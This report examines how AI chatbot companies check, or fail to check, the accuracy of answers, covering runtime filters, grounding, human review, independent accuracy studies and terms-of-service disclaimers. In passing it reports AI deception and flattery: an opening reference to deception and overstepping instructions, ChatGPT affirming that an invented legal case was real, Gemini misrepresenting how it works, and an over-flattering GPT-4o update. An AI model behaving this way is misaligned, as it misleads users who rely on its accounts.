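The reported faults were deception and overstepping instructions, and nothing in these accounts suggests that wrong answers to factual questions played any part. Deception and inaccuracy can overlap, since a model that falsely claims to have checked something is both deceptive and inaccurate. But a chatbot can show no deception in these tests and still give the wrong birthday for Adam Kalai.

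### What outside raters find missing

The best-known independent rating of these disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere. In its third edition, from December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, with 95. Elon Musk's company xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in the middle.

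The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use the models and are affected by them after release. The last gap matters most here because even an excellent test before release can't show which wrong answers people later believe. The score fell from 58 to 40 partly because the researchers added new, harder questions and rated several companies for the first time. The index measures openness, so a company would gain points for publishing even a very high error rate.

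After OpenAI raised some of the scores in its launch announcement, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the Astra system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. OpenAI noted in the announcement that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", which means it took the best result from any setting for how long the model reasons. Someone who asks ChatGPT a quick question will often use a different setting from the one that produced the published score.

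## What AI companies check after release

Companies surround the tested model with software that screens questions, runs searches and screens answers, so people don't use the model on its own. If someone in Britain asks a chatbot for the deadline for a paper tax return, the right answer is 31 October. A chatbot could easily give 31 January, the deadline for online returns, and anyone who trusted that date would risk a penalty.

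In its transparency note for its chatbot, Copilot, Microsoft (2026) describes what happens to such a question. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic describe the process across several pages, but their chatbots follow much the same steps.

| Step | Checked for | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| The question arrives | Harm, breaches of policy | Software |
| The chatbot searches, if it needs to | Relevance and recency of pages, illegal material, exposed personal data | Search software and language models |
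| The model writes | Its own slips, if it is a reasoning model | The same model |
| The answer is ready | Harm, breaches of policy; in Gemini, also the quality of rival drafts | Software |
| The answer appears with any links | Truth, if the user opens the links | The user |
| The company stores the conversation | Abuse; in some conversations, quality and accuracy | Software, employees and contractors |

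### From the question to the answer

Copilot first sends the question, the earlier conversation and Microsoft's standing instructions through several classifiers. A classifier is a program that sorts material into categories, and Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter. Copilot's classifiers check for harmful or inappropriate content, so they let a question about tax through.

The other companies' runtime filters have the same purpose. OpenAI says in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that its tools scan prompts, uploads and the model's replies for harm and policy breaches, and that it usually responds with a warning or a block. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each a version of Claude that looks for one kind of harm (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, the software can steer the reply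 with added instructions or, in a few cases, stop it. Anthropic admits in *Our Approach to User Safety* that its filters can miss harmful content and flag harmless content.

A second model already reads many conversations as they happen. A company could have it look for false statements too, but that is harder. Software can often recognize malware or abuse from the text alone, but it can't tell from the text alone whether a deadline is 31 January or 31 October. It would need to find good evidence about each claim, which would add cost and delay to every answer. Anthropic already has to run its classifiers over trillions of tokens without using too much computing power.

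Once the question has passed, Copilot's software decides whether to search the web and which language model should answer. If there is a search, the model bases its reply on what Microsoft calls "high-ranking content from the web". According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, ChatGPT's search software weighs the relevance and recency of pages and may leave out sites that contain illegal material or expose personal data. OpenAI also says it intends its ranking to help users find reliable information. But ranking the tax authority's website first is a judgment about the site, and nothing has yet checked the chatbot's sentence against the page.

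A chatbot's sources also aren't necessarily as good as those of the search engine behind it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical questions, notes that Google's ordinary search ranks academic and government sites above commercial ones for health. It cites emerging evidence that Google's AI Overviews may draw on weaker sources than ordinary search does.

After searching, Google's chatbot Gemini drafts several versions of a reply and checks each one against the company's safety policies, according to Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*. Software then ranks the remaining drafts by quality and shows the user the best. Google calls the safety check a "double-check", but it filters out harmful or offensive material. Google doesn't define quality, so the ranking could favor accurate drafts. But it compares the drafts only with one another, so if they all give the same wrong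 date, such as 31 January, the best one is still wrong. Google last updated this account in July 2024, so the details may have changed.

Copilot also has output classifiers, but they look for the same kinds of problems as the classifiers that screened the question, so they don't catch a wrong tax deadline. The answer then appears on the screen, with links below it if the chatbot has searched.

None of this documentation from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic describes an independent check of the truth of every answer. One of the companies could be running such a check without mentioning it, but that seems unlikely, because it would be an excellent selling point. All four tell users to verify important information themselves. Microsoft does test Copilot for "ungrounded content", meaning statements without support in the sources, and updates its tests whenever the product changes, but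 this doesn't check the individual answer a user gets to a question about tax, for example. Microsoft also defines Copilot's performance broadly, as whether the application "performs as users expect", rather than by accuracy.

### How sources and second looks let errors through

Grounding is the safeguard users are most likely to notice, and Google lists three ways it can go wrong. Gemini may send the search engine a poor query, misinterpret the results, or use them badly in the reply. With the tax question, the model might search for "tax return deadline" and leave out the word "paper". It might also find a page with both dates and give the wrong one for paper returns. In either case, the user could see a false statement above a link to the tax authority's website. The page can also be wrong or out of date.

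A link that doesn't support a sentence is a warning sign but not proof of a mistake. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the cited pages didn't support about 11% of claims, usually because they didn't mention the claim and much less often because they contradicted it. Many unsupported weather claims came from Google's own forecast data, so they could still be accurate.

Gemini used to offer something closer to a fact check. In 2024, users could press a "Double-check response" button to search Google for material related to each statement. Google said at the time that green highlighting meant the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement, while orange meant it had found content likely to be different, or nothing relevant. Statements without highlighting either made no factual claim or had too little information available to evaluate them.

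Google later advertised the feature as "Built-in fact checking". According to Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a case study in interface design, users who pressed the button saw messages such as "Evaluating Gemini's statements" and "Check completed". Those messages overstate what comparing similar text can do. A popular myth would probably turn green because many websites repeat it, and a true statement might turn orange if it is too obscure for any website to mention. The false statement about paper tax returns could also turn green, since it closely resembles true statements about online returns. And because Gemini often relies on Google Search to write its answers, the same bad page could cause an error in the answer and lead the check to miss it.

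The button also did nothing until someone pressed it, after the answer was already on the screen. It may no longer exist. Google's current help page on the subject, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes only a button that lists sources.

Reasoning models automatically check their own work. They write out intermediate steps before answering, which gives them a chance to correct arithmetic errors and contradictions. This helps much less when the model lacks a fact, because the same weights produce both the draft and the review. Both models that Kalai and colleagues compared on SimpleQA were reasoning models, and they still gave many wrong answers. A search tool can help, since the model may use it to look up a doubtful date before replying.

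A second model could be more independent, and Microsoft offers one through Critique, a feature of Researcher, Copilot's tool for writing long reports. OpenAI's GPT drafts the report, and Anthropic's Claude then revises it for structure and completeness. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* says that Critique also favors reputable sources and makes sure that key statements have clear citations. Of the features these companies document, Critique is the closest to a routine second check, but ordinary Copilot chats don't include it. Users need a Copilot license, and according to another Microsoft help page, Critique is available only to members of a program for trying experimental features.

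A second model helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a draft contains 100 false statements and the reviewing model misses one in ten, so 10 remain. If both models learned 40 of those errors from the same misleading websites, the reviewer will probably miss all 40, plus 6 of the other 60, so 46 remain. These numbers are invented, but models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they are likely to share some errors.

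Users can't rely on a chatbot to tell them whether it has checked an answer. Google warns in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources. When Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in the Avianca case, asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had invented was real, it answered that it was.

### Who reads conversations afterwards

Anyone who believes that Google employs people to check Gemini's answers is partly right. Google says in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that human reviewers, including contractors, look at "a subset of chats". They judge whether Gemini's responses were "low quality, inaccurate or harmful" and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models.

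But the reviewers see an answer only after the user has received it. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to contractors, so a contractor who spots the wrong tax deadline presumably can't warn the person who asked. The correction might help a later user if Google trains a new model on it. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

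OpenAI lets a limited number of employees and contractors read ChatGPT conversations for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a technical problem, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Staff may review conversations flagged by automated systems or users to decide on a warning or another penalty. For training, OpenAI may send selected portions of conversations to contractors for labeling. Only the labeling is likely to involve much checking of whether ordinary answers are right.

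By default, Anthropic doesn't let employees read a conversation unless the user agrees to share it with feedback or the company needs to read it to enforce its usage policy. If a user allows Anthropic to train on their chats, a few staff who work on training can also see them, after software removes the user's ID (Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*).

These limits protect privacy, but they also mean that staff find fewer factual errors. Users can change their settings to further limit what staff read. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, and Gemini users can turn off "Keep activity" or open a temporary chat. Google still allows human review of those chats to protect the company, its users and the public. Users can thus stop reviews for inaccurate answers, but not reviews for abuse.

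### What a complaint can change

A user who discovers that a chatbot gave the wrong tax deadline can press a thumbs-down button. Anthropic recommends this in *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, along with checking the sources Claude cites. Microsoft's operations teams review feedback on Copilot, and Google has specially trained teams for feedback on Gemini. If a Gemini user has turned off "Keep activity", sending feedback also gives Google the last 24 hours of their chats. The companies describe feedback as a way to improve their products, and none promises to send the user a corrected answer.

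Improvements to the model itself have to wait for further training. OpenAI uses people's conversations in that training, but one complaint among millions may not change the next version. Complaints about search can have a faster effect, because OpenAI can block a reported result from appearing in ChatGPT. That would help if a website had given the wrong deadline, but not if the website was right and the model misread it.

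Companies can also fix a problem with a single topic. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, to find out when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that directed people with questions about the election to authoritative sources such as TurboVote, a voter information service. The banner gave users a better place to look before they acted on Claude's answers, though it didn't correct the answers themselves. This approach works for events that a company can foresee and considers important enough, but companies are unlikely to design a banner for something as narrow as each tax rule.

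People have a stronger claim to a correction when the false statement is about them. Google acknowledges that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may give them the right to have inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses corrected. A man whom Gemini wrongly describes as a convicted fraudster, for example, can request a correction through the "Report legal issue" option in the menu below the response. For other errors, such as a wrong tax deadline, users have the thumbs-down button.

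When an update makes a chatbot worse for everyone, the company can restore the previous version. OpenAI did this quickly with the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering, about four days after the release was complete. That fault showed up in a huge number of conversations. A mistake about one tax deadline would be much harder to notice and could last far longer. Restoring an old version also doesn't correct answers people have already read.

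## Independent tests of live chatbots and records of what users do

AI companies publish few figures on how often ordinary answers are wrong. Broadcasters, consumer groups and researchers have tried to measure this by asking live chatbots questions. Their results range from 9% of answers being wrong to 45% having a serious fault, largely because they asked different questions and counted different things as faults.

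### News questions

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The BBC led the study, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated it. They took the questions from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and didn't choose them for difficulty. According to the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written them.

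The journalists found a significant accuracy problem, meaning one that could materially mislead the reader, in 20% of answers. The better-known figure of 45% covers significant problems of every kind, including poor sourcing (31%) and missing context (14%). The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), applies the word "misrepresent" to all 45%, which goes too far because that figure would include an answer with correct facts but no links.

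Gemini accounts for much of the 45%. Without it, the figure would be about 34%. Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems 72% of the time, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three chatbots. All four had accuracy problems at similar rates, from 18% to 22%.

Many errors came from outdated information. Weeks after Pope Francis died in April 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named him as the current pope, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. Error rates varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

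The broadcasters aren't neutral judges, since they compete with chatbots for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do. That instruction may have caused some of the sourcing problems, though it also made it easy for the journalists to spot misquotations of their own outlet.

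### Consumer questions with planted mistakes

Which? tested six AI tools in September 2025 with 40 questions about money, law, health, diet, consumer rights and travel. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* explains that Which? experts scored 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and combined the ratings. The combined scores rank Perplexity first, ChatGPT second from last and Meta AI last, but they don't measure how often each tool made errors.

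The questions on each subject included one with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. In one, the testers asked how to invest their £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, when the limit was £20,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could have led a saver to break the tax rules. Someone who is sure of a wrong figure has no reason to look it up, so it is especially unhelpful when a chatbot doesn't correct it.

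Laughlin suggests putting the same question to two or three tools. That would have worked for the ISA question, but not for a question about delayed flights. All the tools suggested that passengers get compensation only if the airline is at fault, when in fact the airline has to prove that extraordinary circumstances caused the disruption.

### Google's AI Overviews

For the New York Times, the startup Oumi tested the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results. It ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, the benchmark of short factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own model to check whether the cited sources supported every claim. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's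 AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article. But the share of correct answers whose cited sources didn't support every claim rose from 37% to 56%.

Out of every 100 overviews in the February test, about 9 were wrong. Of the 91 that were right, about 51 contained something that the linked sources didn't back up. That leaves about 40 that were right and fully supported, close to Oumi's own figure of 39.

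An overview that gives the right year for a museum's opening but adds one unsourced detail about the building counts as correct but unsupported, even if the detail is true. Oumi also compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it would have missed support elsewhere on the page. Its software may also be too strict. *Does the Citation Matter?* compared the public version with human coders. The software and the coders disagreed on 19 statements, and in 16 of them the coders found support that the software had missed. Oumi used a newer version and found few mistakes when it checked 25 overviews by hand, but that is a small sample.

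*Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that 11% of claims were unsupported, well below Oumi's figure of 33%. The researchers, from Washington University in St. Louis, read the full text of the cited pages and used trending searches, about half of them on sports. Even so, a fully supported overview may well be the exception in both studies. The overviews in the Washington University study contained 13 claims on average, so if unsupported claims were scattered at random, only about 22% of overviews would have none (0.89 to the power of 13). The real share is likely to be higher, because unsupported claims probably cluster.

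Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The first objection is weaker because, as Oumi points out, Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on Google's corrected version. The Times also estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, assuming that each of its 5 trillion searches a year produces an overview. If only 18% do, as Pew Research Center found in March 2025, the total is about 9 million an hour, and fewer if everyday searches are easier than SimpleQA.

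### False claims spread by foreign governments

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). They asked one neutral question about each story and one that assumed it was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. To count as a debunking, an answer had to be correct from the start, analyze the claim accurately and reach the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time.

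They also failed less often than ordinary search results, even though NPR judged search leniently. A page of results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood, so a page with nine false stories and one good fact-check would pass. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories they addressed.

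This is encouraging, but NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories, so reliable reporting on them was probably available to the chatbots. NPR cites research by Morgan Wack in which AI tools made more errors when reliable sources were scarce. In September, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) covered a less favorable test by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. In NPR's test, however, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at rates largely similar to those of search engines.

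### Why the rates differ and how they have moved

| Test | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, mid-2025 | News | Significant inaccuracy | 20% |
| EBU and BBC, mid-2025 | News | Any significant problem | 45% |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Short factual questions | Wrong answer | 9% |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Short factual questions | Wrong answer or any unsupported claim | 61% |
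| NPR, July 2026 | Foreign propaganda | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |

Oumi's two rates come from the same answers, so the definition of a fault can affect the rate more than the choice of product does. Even on accuracy alone, the broadcasters' 20% is about twice Oumi's 9%. The broadcasters asked about news, which changes by the hour, while a SimpleQA question has one settled answer. Google often showed no AI Overview for the broadcasters' questions, so AI Overviews leave some of the hardest questions unanswered. The broadcasters also tested older models, including GPT-4o.

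The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024. The share of answers the BBC checked that had any significant problem fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the later one. The share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, but that drop is within sampling error for 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other. The first round mostly used paid versions of the chatbots and the second used free ones, which would hide some improvement. The second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

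No newer round seems to have appeared. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). All four companies have updated their assistants since the 2025 round, so the 45% is probably too high for today's products. Invented sources, like those Steven Schwartz cited in the Avianca case, have become rare in chatbots that search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that they accounted for only 1% to 2% of citations.

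Future rounds will need new questions because Bing stopped producing AI summaries for NPR's failed searches after NPR shared them with Microsoft. Repeating the same test would make Bing look better than it is.

### How often people open the sources

A Munich court rejected Google's defense that users can check the linked sources for themselves, according to The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words*. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed Pew's browsing records from 900 US adults in March 2025 in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. People clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

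People clicked less when an overview appeared, even after the researchers accounted for each person's habits and the type of query. The type of query matters because people may need fewer clicks for the kinds of question that produce overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* also cites a randomized field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so the overviews themselves probably cause much of the drop.

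If 9% of overviews are wrong, as in Oumi's test, 1,000 visits to pages with an overview will turn up 90 wrong answers. If people are no more likely to click when the answer is wrong, they will open a cited source for about one of those 90.

The 1% figure is probably a little low, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links, and a phone may show none until the user taps for more. But even if every click on an ordinary result counted as a check, people would have checked in only about 9% of visits.

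These records are less useful for chatbots because only 13% of the panel visited an AI tool's website that month, and the tracking didn't cover apps (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025, *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*). One in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The click rate could still be very low, since a person who opens one link for every fifty answers can truthfully say they click through. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), an experiment with several ways of displaying sources, participants opened a source's full text less than once per round with every design.

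### What people type back

Users question chatbots far more often than they open links. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), Biswas and Lin, two information scientists at the University of Pittsburgh, paired 489,283 chatbot answers with the user's next message and had a language model classify the replies. Among replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for evidence or confirmation, disputed the answer or proposed an alternative.

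That figure leaves out every answer that got no reply. The study covered 98,007 conversations, and most presumably ended with such an answer. If all of them did, and three-quarters of those answers were checkable, as with the other answers, the share would fall to about 24%. It would fall further if the study included conversations with only one question and one answer. Users had also chosen to publish many of the conversations, perhaps because they had caught the chatbot in a mistake.

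Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot usually gives a better response when asked to look at the evidence again.

Many answers sound better sourced than they are. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The saved conversations may be missing some links that users saw.

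People also seem to check less when the result looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. When Claude produced something like a document or code, the share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower. Anthropic notes that users may have tested the code elsewhere. Other users may not realize there is anything to check. *WildClaims* (2025) estimates that 18% to 51% of ChatGPT conversations, depending on the method, contain factual claims that need verification. Many of these claims come up in creative writing or editing. Someone who asks for help with a speech may not notice that the chatbot has added a statistic.

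### Checks that leave no record

A person who doubts a tax deadline a chatbot gives may call an accountant, look at last year's letter or remember the right date. None of this appears in a browsing record or a chat log. If the person then continues the chat, Biswas and Lin's method counts the answer as accepted.

Browsing records don't always show that someone checked an answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that about two-thirds of all searches in its data ended with the person browsing elsewhere on Google or leaving without clicking a result. That group would include someone who typed in the tax authority's address to confirm a date, along with everyone who had moved on to something else. A click on a source isn't necessarily a check, because the person may just want to read more.

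These studies also didn't record whether each answer was right or how much depended on it, so they can't measure overreliance. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for nineteen film recommendations and one drug dose, and looks up only the dose, has checked just 5% of the answers but has relied on the chatbot sensibly.

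## What the terms of service and on-screen warnings say

People rarely open the sources under an AI answer, but by using a chatbot they accept a contract that requires them to check what it writes. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January for users outside Europe, users must evaluate output for accuracy before they use or share it, "including using human review as appropriate". That review is left to the user or someone the user finds. OpenAI has its own human reviewers, but its *Europe Terms of Use* mention them only as a way to find content that breaks the rules.

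OpenAI has tightened this wording. In its March 2023 terms, it told users that they "should" evaluate the accuracy of output (OpenAI, 2023), and it now tells them that they "must". OpenAI is unlikely to close an account because its owner trusted an answer without checking it, so the change probably matters only in a dispute. Users also agree not to treat ChatGPT as a sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. They may not use its output about a person to make important decisions about that person, so a landlord who asks ChatGPT whether to accept a tenant and follows its advice is breaking the contract.

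### Four sets of consumer terms

Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the November 2025 terms of five AI companies and found that some were much stricter than others. On accuracy, though, the companies take much the same position. The table compares OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) and Microsoft's Copilot terms (2025). SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the chatbot Grok.

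| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI | Microsoft (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of this version | 1 January 2026 | 8 October 2025 | 27 October 2026 | 24 October 2025 |
| Accuracy | Output "may not always be accurate" | Output may contain "material inaccuracies" | Output may contain "hallucinations" | Copilot "can make mistakes" |
| Who must check | The user, before using or sharing output | The user, before relying on output | The user, before using or sharing output | The user, before deciding or acting |
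| Warranty of accuracy | None | None | None | None |
| Most the company would pay | $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $100 or the last 6 months' fees, whichever is more | $100 or the fees paid, whichever is more | No figure in the Copilot terms; the wider Microsoft Services Agreement also applies |
| Disputes with US users | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in two Texas counties, or arbitration if that clause fails | Arbitration |

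Anthropic gives the most useful warning of the four. It cautions that answers may look accurate "because of their level of detail or specificity", as the invented *Varghese* case did in the Avianca lawsuit. Microsoft warns that the sources Copilot uses may be unreliable or irrelevant.

Anthropic also has an unusually strict rule against relying on Claude to buy or sell securities, which it lists among forbidden uses such as hacking and deceiving people. British users who told Which? that they rely on AI for financial advice would be breaking this rule if they picked shares with Claude.

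### What the legal clauses mean

All four companies provide their chatbots without promising that they will work well, and three of them use the phrase "as is", which means the customer accepts the product with any faults it has. The law often adds some warranties, or enforceable promises about quality, automatically, such as a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI exclude these too. OpenAI also says it doesn't warrant that its services will be accurate.

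A limitation of liability restricts what a customer can recover if the company is at fault. OpenAI excludes some losses, such as lost profits, and caps the rest. Suppose a person has paid $20 a month for two years and loses $5,000 because of a wrong answer. They could recover at most $240 from OpenAI, $120 from Anthropic and $480 from SpaceXSI, whose cap counts all the fees paid under the contract. Someone on a free plan could recover at most $100 from any of the three. In either case, the person would first have to show that the company was liable. Anthropic's terms exclude liability even for direct losses, so its cap would matter only if a court rejected that exclusion.

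An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's costs. Suppose a user publishes Claude's false statement that a local builder is a convicted fraudster, and the builder sues Anthropic. Under Anthropic's terms, the user would have to pay the company's legal fees and any damages. Microsoft and SpaceXSI ask individual users for a similar promise, while OpenAI asks only businesses and organizations for one. So a person who believes the company will pay for a wrong answer may have agreed to pay the company's costs instead.

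In arbitration, a private decision-maker settles the dispute instead of a judge or jury, and the result is normally binding. OpenAI's terms also bar customers from joining a class action. This matters most for small losses, because few people would hire a lawyer over a $100 tax penalty, even if a chatbot gave thousands of them the same wrong deadline. OpenAI lets individuals go to small claims court instead. If at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar complaints within 90 days of each other, an arbitrator hears their claims in batches of up to 50. SpaceXSI also sets time limits of one year for claims under federal law and two years and a day for those under state law.

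The companies write these terms themselves, and courts don't always enforce them. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI acknowledge that some places don't allow certain exclusions.

### What changes for European users

European versions of the terms give consumers more protection. In its version for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, OpenAI commits to "reasonable skill and care" and leaves consumers' statutory rights intact. Users can go to their local courts, and the $100 cap applies only to business use. If OpenAI has acted with professional diligence, it accepts responsibility only for losses that result from its breach of the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted the terms.

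Suppose ChatGPT gives someone in Britain the wrong deadline for a paper tax return, and the tax authority charges a penalty. The user could argue that the loss was foreseeable, since OpenAI warns of wrong answers in its terms. OpenAI could reply that the user had agreed to check. The European terms give users a better chance of compensation than the American ones, but both have the same accuracy clause, so European users still have a duty to check.

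SpaceXSI has similar liability terms for European consumers but sends their disputes to Irish courts. Anthropic also has a separate European version. In a Hacker News thread started by lpcvoid, a commenter quoted a clause from it in which users agree not to use Claude for "any commercial or business purposes", and found it funny that a plan called Pro "cannot be used professionally".

### What businesses and hospitals get

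In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI promises business customers that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". But it expressly declines to promise that the content will be accurate, and it makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating it. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, apparently an earlier agreement, contain the same refusal to promise accuracy.

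OpenAI protects its business customers against copyright and other intellectual property claims. Suppose an advertising agency uses ChatGPT to write a brochure for a pharmacy, and an author sues the agency for copying a passage. OpenAI would normally cover the agency's legal costs and damages without an upper limit, with exceptions such as when the agency should have known the text was copied. This protection doesn't apply if the brochure instead contains a wrong dose and a patient sues. OpenAI disclaims responsibility for the content and limits most other claims to the fees the agency paid in the previous 12 months.

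The difference makes some commercial sense. OpenAI can reduce the risk of a copyright claim by choosing its training data and filtering out copied passages, but it has much less control over what a customer does with a wrong figure.

Business customers can also request an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's security controls. The audit concerns data protection, but an employee who hears that an auditor has approved ChatGPT could easily assume that it covered the answers.

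OpenAI's product for hospitals comes with even more explicit instructions to check. According to OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, users of ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its information and shouldn't rely "primarily or solely" on its output when making decisions about a patient. They may not use it to analyze medical images or heart tracings. Healthcare customers can sign an addendum that allows the product to handle protected patient information. An ordinary ChatGPT account doesn't include that kind of arrangement, although some of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed thought that the health privacy law HIPAA protected their chats.

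The financial products have similar terms. OpenAI warns that data and output may be "inaccurate, delayed, or outdated" and leaves customers responsible for their decisions. Anthropic clarified its rules for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance in a policy that took effect on 12 November, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

Software companies that build products on these models can pass the duty of checking answers to their own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software agreements in which the customer accepts that factual statements in the output need independent checking. An accountant who buys a tax program that uses Claude may therefore have agreed to check Claude's answers without dealing with Anthropic.

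Checking is even harder when the AI acts on its own, because an agent may already have bought the wrong train ticket by the time its user looks. OpenAI makes users responsible for what its personal agents, called dots, do, including purchases, and expects users to provide "oversight appropriate to the task". Microsoft and SpaceXSI also hold users responsible for the actions of their AI.

### Copilot "for entertainment purposes only"

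Microsoft's October 2025 terms contained the bluntest disclaimer: "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only". A warning not to rely on Copilot for important advice followed. By 31 March 2026 the sentence had reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where a post by the user lpcvoid received 410 points in eight hours. It spread across social media in April. ITPro noted that Microsoft was already facing a backlash over how heavily it was building Copilot into Windows.

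Microsoft dismissed the sentence as out of date, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. Briefly's *Microsoft says Copilot isn't just 'for entertainment purposes'* quotes the company calling it "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a companion to the search engine Bing. Microsoft said the wording no longer reflected how people used Copilot and promised to change it in the next update.

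This explanation is only partly convincing. ITPro found that earlier terms, going back to 2023, did describe the services as "for entertainment purposes". But Microsoft rewrote the terms in October 2025 to make them "clearer and simpler", and added the word "only". The same revision added rules for shopping through Copilot and for having it carry out tasks, neither of which is entertainment. Perhaps whoever revised the old sentence didn't consider whether it was still true.

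Some of the criticism also compared the clause with claims about a different product. For example, *Briefly* contrasts it with praise that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave Microsoft 365 Copilot in January. The consumer terms generally don't apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is a separate set of products. The better comparison is with Microsoft's description of the consumer product. In the terms themselves, Microsoft welcomes users to "your personal AI companion" and later tells them not to rely on it for important advice.

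In September 2026 Microsoft changed its wider Services Agreement to clarify which versions of Copilot it covers, according to Microsoft's *Updates*. The entertainment sentence is the only one in the Copilot terms that contradicts the product's purpose, but deleting it would do little for users' legal position, because Microsoft separately refuses to give any warranty and tells people to use Copilot at their own risk.

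### Short warnings, advertising and the argument over both

Most people are more likely to see the short warning near the chat box than the terms of service. In 2025 ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Claude's was "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." Both are clear and true, and ChatGPT's is more realistic than OpenAI's terms because it limits checking to important information, while the terms make no exception for minor requests such as film recommendations. But users can't learn from either warning how often mistakes happen, or that nobody has compared the answer with evidence, so they could still think that staff catch most mistakes.

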